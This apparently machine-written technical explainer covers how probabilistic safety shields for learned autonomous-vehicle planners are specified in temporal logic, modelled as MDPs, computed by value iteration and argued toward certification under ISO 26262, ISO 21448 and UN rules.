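# Certifying probabilistic safety guarantees for learned autonomous vehicle planners under functional-safety standards

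## Learned planners, shields and safety certification

A learned planner chooses an automated vehicle's manoeuvre or trajectory, and its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by engineers. A probabilistic shield supervises such a planner. For each action the planner selects, the shield computes the probability that the vehicle will break a formally written safety rule, and it blocks or replaces the action when that probability is too high. Engineers can prove properties of a shield that are very hard to prove of a large neural network, but the resulting guarantees are probabilistic.

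Manufacturers also have to satisfy safety standards and vehicle authorities. The main standard for vehicle electronics is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published in 2011 and revised in 2018. A guarantee that holds with high probability, but not always, may support a safety certification, depending on what the probability refers to and what kind of failure the assessor is looking for.

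### Where the planner sits

Engineers commonly split an automated vehicle's software into three stages. Perception turns camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. The planner uses that list to pick a manoeuvre, such as slowing for a crosswalk, or a trajectory, meaning a path with a speed at every point. Control software converts the choice into steering, braking and throttle commands. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) follows the same split, with separate clauses on verifying sensing, planning algorithms and actuation.

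The shield sits between the planner and control. It typically uses the same perception output as the planner, and either passes on the planner's action or replaces it with a fallback action, such as braking. If perception misses a pedestrian entirely, a shield that relies on it cannot react to them either.

### Why test drives leave a gap

A conventional planner might contain a line of code that slows the car whenever a person stands within two metres of a crosswalk. A reviewer can read that line and see that it covers every such person in any weather, including weather nobody tested. A learned planner has no such line, only a very large number of numerical weights that training adjusted until the outputs were good on the training data. A test drive shows its output only for the situations that came up on that drive. If the planner slows for a hundred pedestrians, that is decent evidence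 that it will slow for the next one who looks much like them, but weaker evidence that it will slow for somebody kneeling at the kerb to tie a shoelace with the sun low behind them. ISO lists poor robustness to varying sensor input and unexpected behaviour from decision-making algorithms among the causes of hazards, and notes that they are particularly relevant to machine learning.

A manufacturer can count collisions over many encounters instead of analyzing individual situations. Suppose it wants to show that its planner causes a collision in fewer than 1 in 10,000 crosswalk encounters. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of *n* encounters in a row without a collision would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls below 5% only when *n* reaches about 30,000. The manufacturer therefore needs about 30,000 collision-free encounters to make its claim with 95% confidence, all drawn from the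 mix of streets, weather and people that its customers will meet. Retraining the network produces a different planner, so the count arguably has to restart from zero.

That is for one type of encounter. For the whole of driving, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe an "Approval Trap": a company that builds the vehicle first, treats it as a black box and then tries to measure its failure rate on the road would need a substantial fleet and many years. (Their framework underpinned the development and regulatory approval of BMW's first "eyes-off" driving system, so they have been through the process.)

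Werling and colleagues reduce the amount of testing needed by using knowledge of the system's internal structure. In their worked example, which concerns perception rather than planning, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, Werling and colleagues estimate the three miss probabilities at 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. Braking fails only when two or more sensors miss together, which has a probability of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Testing the combined system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as much data. This saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If the same fog blinds the camera and the lidar, the estimated failure probability is too low.

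A shield similarly replaces much of the test driving needed to show that a planner is safe with an argument based on the system's structure. This argument is reliable only to the extent that its assumptions hold.

### The shield as a supervisor

Shielding comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced a shield that stops the learner from violating a safety requirement. The requirement is written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a time limit. Building the shield requires only this requirement, a simplified model of the environment, and the inputs and outputs that the shield can observe, not knowledge of the learner's internals. A vehicle manufacturer can therefore retrain its planner, or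 replace it with another supplier's, without redoing the analysis of the shield, whereas evidence from test drives carries over less easily to the new planner.

To build a shield, someone has to supply at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which states. The 2017 paper argues that this is unavoidable, since without such a model there is no way to know what to forbid. It reports that shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in its experiments. On a public road, however, the environment includes other people, and their behavior is harder to model than that of a robot in a grid.

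The later sections use the following example, with numbers invented to make the arithmetic easy. A car approaches a crosswalk where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. In the traffic model, the pedestrian steps out with probability 0.02. The planner can maintain speed or slow down.

- If the car keeps its speed and the pedestrian steps out, a collision follows half the time, even with the best later braking. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01.
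- If the car slows down and the pedestrian steps out, a collision follows in 0.5% of cases. The risk is 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001.

The figure of 0.01 assumes the best later braking, so it is the lowest risk attainable in the model once the car has kept its speed. If the planner selects "keep speed", the shield compares the two figures and finds that this action is a hundred times as risky as the alternative. It then makes the car slow down, under the sort of rule that a later section sets out, and the car is safe with probability 0.9999.

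Some shields are stricter. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) builds on a framework that lets a learning agent take only provably safe actions. A software tool extracts a monitor from a formal model of the controller, and the monitor returns "true" exactly when that model permits the action in the current state. In the crosswalk example, slowing down still leaves a risk of 0.0001, so if the rule is "never collide" and the pedestrian may step out at any moment, neither action passes. The car would have to stop or creep beside every occupied kerb. A probabilistic shield tolerates a small risk so that the car can make progress, and an assessor will want to ask about this tolerance.

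The assessor may also ask about the 0.02 probability that a pedestrian steps out, since pedestrians may be more willing to step out in front of a car that is visibly slowing. If slowing raises that probability to 0.2, the risk of slowing becomes 0.001, ten times the original figure, even though the shield's arithmetic is correct.

### Malfunctions and performance limits

Suppose the car hits the pedestrian. The cause could be a malfunction, such as a memory fault that corrupts the brake command or a programming error that makes the control software drop it. The collision could also happen with every component working as designed, if the planner keeps its speed because its training data included few pedestrians half hidden by parked vans.

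The car industry handles these two cases under different standards. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. This includes random hardware failures, like the memory fault, and systematic failures, like the programming error. ISO 21448 covers safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from performance limits or an incomplete specification when nothing is broken. ISO explicitly places the shortcomings of algorithms based on artificial intelligence under ISO 21448, so the planner's mistake with the parked vans belongs there.

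The division exists because ISO 26262 assumes the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it. In an example from Werling and colleagues, if the description of the driving system doesn't require it to adapt to bad road surfaces, driving too fast into a pothole is not a malfunction, and an ISO 26262 analysis provides no protection against it. A new edition is being prepared, and its part on supporting processes went out for a draft ballot on 14 October 2026. That part still excludes the nominal performance of electronic systems, according to the scope statement in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety*.

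The boundary between functional safety and safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is disputed. When a learned planner makes the same error every time a scene recurs, the error looks much like a systematic fault, and ISO concedes that such shortcomings could be classed that way. It keeps the two separate because their remedies differ. Werling and colleagues reply that the separation duplicates work and can leave gaps in responsibility, and that other industries treat a sensor's insufficiency as a functional safety matter. They avoid both terms in their own framework.

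Both SOTIF and ISO 26262 apply to a shield. Its purpose is to contain the planner's performance limits, which is a SOTIF matter. A bug in the shield's software or a failure of the chip it runs on is a malfunction under ISO 26262. If the shield's traffic model has an incorrect value for pedestrians, that is a SOTIF problem in the shield itself.

ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Developers analyse each hazard to derive an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the most stringent. The ASIL determines which requirements and safety measures apply. It is a grade of rigour, not a collision probability, so no table converts a safety probability of 0.9999 into an ASIL.

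### What "certifying" means

People use "certify" for two different acts. The first is conformity assessment, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes as demonstrating whether a product, process or system meets the relevant requirements, such as those of a standard. Strictly, certification is an independent body's written assurance that the requirements are met. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates, so a manufacturer that wants one for ISO 26262 goes to an outside certification body. The second is the assessment defined in ISO 26262 itself, in which a party with a specified degree of independence examines whether a system or component achieves the standard's objectives.

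The second act is legal approval by a public authority. Where approval is required, a manufacturer may not put the vehicle on the market without it. In the European Union and many other countries, this is type approval, in which the authority approves a type of vehicle that the manufacturer can then build in series. Under a 1958 United Nations agreement, participating countries recognise approvals that others grant under its regulations. The European Commission (2025) notes that this lets manufacturers work to one common set of rules. A certificate of conformity with ISO 26262 is not a legal approval, though the work behind the certificate may well help in obtaining one.

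The rules for approving driverless vehicles are new. The EU has allowed such vehicles in small series for specific uses since 2022, according to Europalov's *Sikkerhetsforordningen for motorvogner 2019* (2026), a Norwegian record of EU legislation. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. These were expected to take effect in about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), but the draft regulation on approvals, No. 185, will take longer. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement of the draft, which counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. It can enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest.

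UNECE's global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles require the manufacturer to show that its system poses no unreasonable risk. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as built around a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe to operate in a given context. The method predates learned planners, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) traces six decades of its use, most notably in the nuclear, defence and automotive sectors.

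For an automated vehicle, this context is its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is designed to work. The ODD of BMW's system is motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so its safety case needs to cover little about crosswalks, whereas a city robotaxi's would have to cover them in detail.

According to the session record on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the draft UN rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a note by the law firm Sidley, likewise finds no single bright-line performance metric in the draft global technical regulation. ISO's definition of "unreasonable risk" has no numerical threshold either, describing it as risk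 that people judge "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts".

The manufacturer of the crosswalk car cannot obtain a pass by comparing its 0.9999 probability of safety with an official threshold. It has to present the figure in a safety case as evidence for some claim, and the assessor has to decide how much of the claim the figure supports. The figure applies to one encounter, after one action, in a model where pedestrians step out 2% of the time. Over 10,000 such encounters, it allows for one collision on average.

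## From driving rules to a temporal-logic specification and a traffic model

The crosswalk risks of 0.01 and 0.0001 came from a traffic model with one pedestrian and two actions. To get such figures for a real road, engineers turn a sentence from a traffic code into a formula, build a model of how the car and the people around it move, and compute how likely the car is to violate the formula in that model. The traffic code leaves many choices in this process to the engineers, and each one affects the final probability.

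### Always, eventually and within k steps

Temporal logic starts from plain statements that are true or false at a given moment, such as "the light is red" or "the car is standing still". The usual connectives combine them: ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or", → for "if … then". Temporal operators then fix when a statement has to hold:

- G φ ("always φ"): φ holds at every moment from now on.
- F φ ("eventually φ"): φ holds at some moment, now or later.
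- F≤k φ ("φ within k steps"): φ holds at some moment no more than k steps away.

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, defines "always" (G) in terms of "eventually" (F). It defines G φ as ¬F ¬φ, meaning that φ always holds if it is never false. The rule "never collide" is G ¬collision, and a car breaks it exactly when F collision is true. The probability of breaking a "never" rule is therefore the probability of reaching a state the rule forbids.

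A rule that says "eventually" is less useful without a deadline. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) gives the example of a car that must eventually stop before the intersection if the light is red. Without the words "before the intersection", the rule becomes G(red → F stopped). A car that has ignored a red light for a minute has not broken this formula, because it may still stop later, so no finite recording of a drive can prove a violation. Replacing F with F≤20 requires the car to stop within twenty steps, and a recording can then show that it failed to. A shield needs rules with this kind of deadline, so that there is a definite moment at which the car has failed.

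### Three logics

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a drive as a sequence of separate moments, with a list of true statements for each. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks a language model's driving decisions, uses a variant of LTL for the German rule on following distance:

G(precedes → keeps_safe_distance)

One driving rule requires the car to keep a safe distance whenever another vehicle is directly ahead. Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats "keeps_safe_distance" as a single true-or-false statement, and the arithmetic behind it is defined outside the formula.

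Signal temporal logic (STL) brings the arithmetic into the formula. It works on real-valued signals, such as speed in metres per second, and its basic statements are inequalities. For the next ten seconds behind another car, the same rule becomes

G[0,10](gap − d_safe ≥ 0)

where d_safe is the required distance. LTL suits systems that move in discrete steps, and STL suits continuous ones, as Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Navigation for Autonomous Vehicles*, explain; they use LTL to plan a route across a grid and STL to steer along it.

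STL also gives a robustness score, which Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* as the amount by which one could disturb a signal before the verdict changed. If the gap always exceeds the required distance by at least 4 m, a disturbance of less than 4 m in that margin cannot cause a violation. The score does not measure how likely a 4 m disturbance is, so a high score does not necessarily mean a low risk. Scores for different rules are also hard to compare, because one may be in metres and another in kilometres per hour. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) give this difficulty as a reason to work with probabilities instead in *ProbGuard*, a monitor that warns when an automated system is likely to break a rule.

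Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) states such probabilities directly. A PCTL rule for the crosswalk might be

P≤0.001[F≤20 collision]

meaning that the probability of a collision within the next 20 steps is at most 0.001. Engineers can also leave the bound open and write P=?[F≤20 collision], which asks a model-checking program to compute the number. The formula inside the brackets describes a single possible future, and the probability is the combined weight of all futures from the current state that fit it. This number is the violation probability, and a shield compares it with a threshold under rules that the next section sets out.

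### A deadline as a counter

Computing the probability of reaching a bad state is straightforward if a snapshot of the traffic shows whether the state is bad, as it does for a collision. A snapshot cannot show a missed deadline, because a car standing at a green light looks the same after one second as after nine.

Wang and colleagues deal with this in a rule for traffic lights. Once the light is green and there is no vehicle or pedestrian ahead with priority, the car must start within 100 time units:

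G((green ∧ no priority vehicle ∧ no priority pedestrian) → F[0,100] speed > 0.5)

A time unit is one control cycle of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. A cycle lasts 100 milliseconds, so the car has 10 seconds. Wang and colleagues add a small counter that runs alongside the traffic model:

1. The counter is idle until the three conditions hold while the car stands still. It then goes to wait(100).
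2. In each later cycle it returns to idle if the car has started, and otherwise drops by one, to wait(99), wait(98) and so on.
3. If the counter stands at wait(0) and the car still hasn't started in the next cycle, the counter goes to a state called viol and stays there for good.

One counter is enough, because the oldest deadline always expires first and starting the car satisfies every pending one. Wang and colleagues then form the product of the model and the specification by pairing each traffic state with each counter state. "Standing at a green light, wait(90)" and "standing at a green light, wait(10)" are now different states, and the second is closer to a violation. In the product, "start within 100 cycles" becomes "never reach viol", which has the same form as "never collide".

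The published counter allows one more cycle than the formula. If the trigger comes at cycle 0, the formula accepts a start up to cycle 100. The counter reaches wait(0) at cycle 100 and still accepts a start at cycle 101, so the car has 10.1 seconds instead of 10. The extra cycle makes little difference at a green light, but Wang and colleagues use the same construction to require an emergency stop within two cycles at a red light, where it lengthens the deadline by half. In a shield on a production car, an error like this would be a systematic fault in the sense of ISO 26262, and a reviewer would be more likely to find it than a test driver.

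The formula itself has a larger problem. Its three conditions matter only at the moment the countdown starts. Suppose a pedestrian steps onto the crossing two seconds later and takes nine seconds to get across. The countdown carries on, and a car that waits for them breaks the rule. The same happens if the light turns red again. An engineer could repair this by also ending the countdown when any of the conditions lapses:

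G(clear_green → F[0,100](speed > 0.5 ∨ ¬clear_green))

where clear_green stands for the three conditions together. For a monitor that only issues warnings, the flaw produces a false alarm. A shield that enforced the original formula would have grounds to block "keep waiting" while somebody was in the road.

### What the wording loses

The green-light rule comes from Article 38 of China's traffic regulations, under which vehicles "are allowed to pass" on green. Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) rewrote this permission as a duty to be moving within two time steps for *LawBreaker*, a tool that searches for situations in which driving software breaks traffic law. Their stated reason is that most traffic laws rely on common sense to fill the gaps, whereas a pass/fail test needs an exact condition. Users of the tool can change the deadline. Wang and colleagues, who build on this work, chose 100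 control cycles, and the law contains neither number.

The formula for yellow lights shows a different loss in translation. The article provides only that vehicles already past the stop line may continue. Sun and colleagues add that a car still short of the line, but within a distance of 3.5 (presumably metres), must come almost to a standstill within three time steps, whatever its speed. A car doing 50 km/h two metres before the line cannot stop before crossing it, so it can satisfy the formula only by braking to a halt inside the junction. If it drives on and clears the junction, it violates the formula. An engineer reviewing a test recording would discard this result, but a shield would enforce the formula before anyone could review it.

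"Safe distance" seems better suited to mathematics, and SanDRA does give a formula for it. In a slightly rearranged form it is

d_safe = v²/(2a) − v_ahead²/(2a_ahead) + v·t

where v and v_ahead are the speeds of the car and of the vehicle ahead, a and a_ahead are their strongest possible decelerations, and t is the car's reaction time. The distance has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances, plus the ground the car covers before it reacts. Take both vehicles at 25 m/s (90 km/h) and a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the stopping distances cancel and d_safe is 7.5 m. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² and the car only at 6 m/s², it is about 28 m. The road and the speeds are the same, and the answer has almost quadrupled because of two parameters that no traffic code supplies.

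Lukas Westhofen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center call the general difficulty the "congruence problem": the formula in the system should mean what the law means to a lawyer (*Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, edited by Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). Because the German distance rule uses the terms "generally" and "large enough", they wrote separate versions for safe satisfaction and safe violation. A car that satisfies the first is clearly within the law, and one that violates the second has clearly broken it. Writing two versions seems more honest than setting a single threshold, since it keeps the doubtful cases visible. A shield would have to enforce the stricter version, which would cause some needless interventions.

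UN regulations require manufacturers to demonstrate compliance with local traffic rules, as Westhofen and colleagues note, so the formulas that encode these rules can become evidence in a safety case. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, call traffic rules "fuzzy and not well defined" and therefore conduct a legal study of each rule before writing it in LTL. They cover dual carriageways, which have no crosswalks or oncoming traffic and are probably among the easier places to start.

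### Building the traffic model

Assigning a probability to a formula requires a model of what happens next. The usual choice is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability P(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the traffic reached that state.

ProbGuard uses a Markov chain, a simpler model without actions, to describe how one particular driving system behaves. That is enough to predict violations. A shield has to compare the planner's action with the alternatives, so its model must include actions. Including them also keeps the learned planner's behavior out of the model.

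In his doctoral thesis at Graz University of Technology, *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) built such a model for a shield in a parking lot. The state holds the car's position along its direction of travel, its speed, and the pedestrian's position in two dimensions. The actions in his experiments are seven pedal settings, from three-quarter braking to three-quarter throttle, and the shield does not change the steering. He rounds the continuous positions and speeds to a grid, which he chose after some trial and error. By his definitions, each cell spans 2 m in position and 2 m/s in speed.

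He models the car and the pedestrian separately and multiplies their probabilities:

P((c, p), a, (c′, p′)) = P_car(c, a, c′) · P_ped(p, p′)

P_car comes from a detailed simulation of a real car, and a later section covers how to estimate such numbers. P_ped depends on neither a nor c, so the modelled pedestrian moves the same way whether the car brakes, accelerates or is absent. The model therefore leaves out people who step out because the car is slowing, a behaviour that could raise the risk of slowing tenfold in the crosswalk example. An MDP can represent this dependence, but the engineer can then no longer simply multiply P_car by P_ped and must supply separate pedestrian probabilities for each speed of the car.

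The pedestrian's movement is another difficulty, because the model draws a new random velocity at every time step, independent of the last. For an adult, this velocity has a standard deviation of 2 m/s in each direction. The random steps mostly cancel out, so over ten time steps the model gives an adult only about a 1.3% chance of getting as far towards the car's path as someone walking steadily at 1.4 m/s, an ordinary pace. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that his pedestrians have no inertia and considers the problem mitigated by their low speeds. That is reasonable over one or two steps, but over ten the model makes normal walking a rare event. Wang and colleagues warn that a statistical guarantee on the estimated probabilities does not cover a model whose states leave out something relevant, as this one's leave out the pedestrian's previous velocity.

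### The lowest achievable violation probability

With the product of model and specification in hand, the shield's designer can compute V_min(s), the lowest violation probability that any way of driving can achieve from state s:

- V_min(s) = 1 if s is a bad state, such as a collision or viol.
- V_min(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′) otherwise, where the sum runs over all next states s′.

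Each action can lead to several next states, each with its own lowest risk. The sum averages those risks for one action, and the minimum is the lowest such average over all actions. The same rule applies at every later state, so V_min is the risk under the safest driving the model allows. The learned planner's risk may well be higher.

The crosswalk needs five states. In the initial one, the pedestrian stands at the kerb and the car approaches. If the pedestrian steps out, the car is either still at full speed or has already slowed. The other two states are "collision" and "passed safely". As before, a car that brakes hard hits the pedestrian half the time at full speed and in 0.5% of cases after slowing. Suppose that without braking the figures are 90% and 30%. Braking is then the better action in both states, so V_min is 0.5 in the first and 0.005 in the second. For the initial state:

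V_min = min(0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0, 0.02 × 0.005 + 0.98 × 0) = min(0.01, 0.0001) = 0.0001

In a larger model, states can lead back to one another, and nobody can work backwards by hand. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, name the two standard methods, linear programming and value iteration. Value iteration starts with 1 for bad states and 0 for all others, then applies the recursion to every state again and again:

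| State | Start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian out, car at full speed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pedestrian out, car slowed | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Pedestrian at kerb, car approaching | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Passed safely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After k passes, the value of a state is the lowest probability of a violation within k steps. In the table, the initial state still has a value of 0 after one pass, because the collision is two steps away. A shield with a one-step horizon would compute zero risk for both "keep speed" and "slow down", so it would not intervene.

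Without a limit on the number of steps, the starting values matter because the recursion can have more than one solution. Setting every state to 1 also satisfies it if no "passed safely" state has its value fixed at 0, since the probabilities for each action add up to 1. V_min is the smallest solution, and iterating from 0 approaches it from below. Stopping early therefore underestimates the risk, which a safety case should not do, so a careful calculation also needs an upper bound.

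The recursion also treats all bad states alike. If the specification contains both "never collide" and "start within 100 cycles of green", a late start counts as much as a collision. Minimizing the combined violation probability could then favour a small chance of a collision over a larger chance of a delay. It seems wiser to keep the deadline out of the shield's safety specification, or to compute the two probabilities separately.

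### Rounding errors and the number of states

A finer grid brings the model closer to the road, and the number of states grows quickly. For a shield at a junction, which plans for the worst case rather than with probabilities, Cano Córdoba uses distances from 0 to 100 m in steps of 2 m and speeds from 0 to 20 m/s in steps of 1 m/s. That makes 51 × 21 = 1,071 combinations for one car. The growth from there is simple multiplication:

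- Two cars: about 1.15 million states.
- Two cars and a 100-cycle countdown, which has 103 states: about 118 million.
- Three cars, without the countdown: about 1.2 billion.

Halving the size of every cell multiplies the total for two cars by about 16. Giving a pedestrian some inertia, with five possible velocities in each of two directions, multiplies the total by 25.

A coarse grid reduces the number of states but distorts the motion. In half a second, the junction model's time step, a car at 1 m/s covers 0.5 m. On a 2 m grid, a model that rounds to the nearest cell would never move that car. An engineer can let the car advance one cell with probability ¼, which gives the right average speed but makes the position less certain than it really is. Alternatively, the engineer can round towards the more dangerous value. Cano Córdoba did something similar at the junction by overestimating acceleration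 and underestimating braking. Even so, he reports that the system sometimes entered states for which the shield had no safe strategy, and he attributes this to discretization. The car never broke the safety specification in those tests, and he expects a fine enough grid to make the errors negligible. Such a grid would also make the model much larger, as the state counts above show.

ProbGuard, by contrast, uses a very coarse traffic model. Its green-light rule contains four true-or-false statements, so there are at most 16 traffic states, or 1,648 with the counter. A model checker can handle that many easily, but a car at 5 km/h and a car at 50 km/h are in the same state. Omitting speed probably does no harm for a rule about starting at a green light, but speed is one of the things that matter most in a collision.

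While a system carries out one decision, the shield designed by Könighofer and colleagues builds a small MDP of the situations the system could reach next and computes the risks only for those. This avoids analysing the full model in advance. They tested the shield on a two-player version of the video game Snake, where a player has nothing to decide until the next corner. A driving planner that picks a new trajectory every tenth of a second leaves much less time for the calculation.

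In the parking lot, Cano Córdoba runs a separate shield for each nearby pedestrian and permits only the actions that all the shields accept. Ten pedestrians therefore require ten small calculations instead of one very large one. However, the shields may have no action in common, for instance if only accelerating avoids one person and only braking avoids another, and he leaves the shield's behaviour undefined in that case. This never happened in his experiments, since braking hard is nearly always safe at parking speeds. Hard braking is less reliably safe on a motorway with a lorry close behind.

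## How a probabilistic shield decides which actions to allow

Once V_min, the lowest achievable violation probability, is known for every state, the shield decides whether to allow an action by comparing two numbers. Researchers have proposed several versions of this comparison, which differ most when the car is already in danger. Suppose for now that the traffic model is exact, so that pedestrians at the kerb step out 2% of the time, as the model predicts.

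### One decision cycle

Each time the planner makes a decision, the shield goes through the same steps:

1. Perception delivers positions and speeds. The shield rounds them to a grid cell and adds the value of any deadline counter, which gives the state s.
2. For each action a, the shield looks up or computes r(a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_min(s′). This is the violation probability if the car takes action a now and then drives as safely as the model allows.
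3. It compares r(a) with a limit. The limit may depend on V_min(s), which is the smallest r(a) in that state.
4. It passes on an action that meets the limit, and replaces one that does not with a fallback action.

At the crosswalk, r is 0.0001 for "slow down" and 0.01 for "keep speed". Neither figure depends on what the planner would do next.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

A pre-shield makes the comparison before the planner chooses and gives the planner a list of permitted actions. A post-shield checks the planner's choice and replaces it if necessary. If "keep speed" is too risky, a pre-shield offers only "slow down", while a post-shield receives "keep speed" and sends "slow down" to the control software.

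A pre-shield needs a planner that can take a list of allowed actions as an input. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), several common learning algorithms have versions that can do this, but adding a pre-shield to other algorithms can be difficult. A post-shield works with a finished planner and requires no changes to it, so a manufacturer that buys its planner from a supplier will probably choose a post-shield.

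Pre-shields and post-shields enforce the same limits, and *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert one into the other. To derive a pre-shield from a post-shield, the designer lists the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The reverse conversion also requires the designer to specify a replacement for each blocked choice.

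The choice of replacement action affects how the car drives. The basic post-shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* substitutes an arbitrary safe action, fixed in advance. The paper also proposes having the planner submit a ranked list, from which the shield takes the first safe action. For example, a planner designed to maintain speed might rank slowing slightly second, and if that is safe, the car avoids an emergency stop. Cano Córdoba instead picks the action that leads to the best next state, measured either by the number of steps to the nearest unsafe state or by the longest sensor delay the state can tolerate while remaining safe. In his grid-world tests, shields using either measure tended to stabilise the system and had to intervene less often.

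When a planner is trained behind a post-shield, the shield replaces any unsafe action the planner proposes with a safe one. If the training program credits the resulting reward to the original proposal, nothing discourages the planner from making it again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* points out that, for this reason, the shield must stay active after training. Penalising unsafe proposals doesn't remove this need, because the trained planner may still make some. A safety case should therefore not count such a planner as a second, independent layer of protection.

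### The classical shield

The shield in that 2017 paper permits no risk at all. It treats traffic as an opponent in a game, who may make any move that the model contains, however unlikely. To find out which states are safe, a program works backwards:

1. It marks every state that violates the safety specification.
2. It adds every state in which, whatever the car does, some move by the traffic leads to a marked state.
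3. It repeats step 2 until it finds no more states to add.

The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the car can avoid a violation forever. The shield permits an action only if every possible next state lies in this region.

The paper's water-tank example shows how early such a shield has to intervene. The tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in per second, and the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened. The shield therefore blocks opening the valve above 93 litres, even though the tank still has room. A shield for a car likewise has to act while there is still room to brake.

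The guarantee holds only while the world behaves within the limits of the model. If the water rises faster than the model allows, the game moves to what the paper calls a "paradise state", which counts as won forever, and the shield then permits every action. This makes sense mathematically because the proof covers only environments that conform to the model. In a car, however, a pedestrian who ran faster than the modelled maximum could switch off the protection just when it was needed. A designer would have to add a separate response for this case, such as braking.

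In ordinary traffic, the winning region may be very small or even empty. On a motorway, the driver in the next lane could swerve at any moment, leaving the vehicle no time to react. If the model includes that move, every state with a car alongside is unsafe, and so is every state that could lead to such a state. Stopping does not help if the specification is "never collide", because another driver can hit a stationary car. Könighofer and colleagues note in their 2025 article that no shield exists if there is no safe action, and that the practical remedy is to relax the safety requirement.

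Even where a classical shield exists, it can block most of what a planner tries to do. Heck and colleagues measured this in small simulated tasks that all had a completely safe strategy. When the agent pursued its goal without regard for safety, the classical shield permitted only 2% of its actions in a corridor with slippery cells and 16% in one of two drone-delivery tasks. When the agent was trained to be cautious, the shield permitted almost 99% of its actions in that same drone task. How much a classical shield restricts a planner therefore depends heavily on the planner, and the shield may have little effect on a cautious one.

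### Worst-case rules with assumptions about other drivers

One way to keep a worst-case guarantee in traffic is to assume limits on what other road users will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), published in 2017 by researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, takes this approach. It sets explicit rules for matters such as following distance, cutting in and right of way. A car that obeys these rules will not cause a collision if the assumptions about others hold, although another road user may still hit it.

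The RSS rule for following distance resembles the safe-distance formula used by SanDRA, but it also allows for the car accelerating during its response time. In an example with two vehicles travelling at 25 m/s, the car behind has a response time of 0.3 seconds. It accelerates at no more than 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at 6 m/s² or more, while the vehicle ahead brakes at no more than 10 m/s². The required gap is about 31 m. If the vehicle ahead hits a stationary lorry and stops almost instantly, the car behind needs about 62 m. A car that obeys the rule can therefore still crash, because the rule assumes a limit on how hard the vehicle ahead decelerates.

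At the crosswalk, an engineer who uses worst-case rules has to decide whether stepping out in front of an approaching car is reasonable behaviour. This in effect replaces the 0.02 probability that the pedestrian steps out with either 1 or 0. If the engineer counts it as reasonable, the car has to slow at every occupied kerb. Otherwise, the rules allow "keep speed", and the analysis leaves out its 1% collision risk.

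Worst-case assumptions treat a pedestrian crudely, but Könighofer and colleagues recommend them where there is too little data to estimate probabilities. They are also easier to refute. A single vehicle braking at 11 m/s² disproves a limit of 10 m/s², whereas disproving a 2% probability requires counting a large number of pedestrians.

### Comparing an action with the safest alternative

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, accept that some situations are risky whatever one does, and that one action may still be much safer than the others. Their shield therefore judges each action against the safest one available. Cano Córdoba writes this test in terms of the probability of avoiding a violation. An action passes if

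1 − r(a) ≥ λ · (1 − V_min)

so its best achievable avoidance probability must be at least λ times that of the safest action. At λ = 1 only the safest actions pass, and at λ = 0 everything does.

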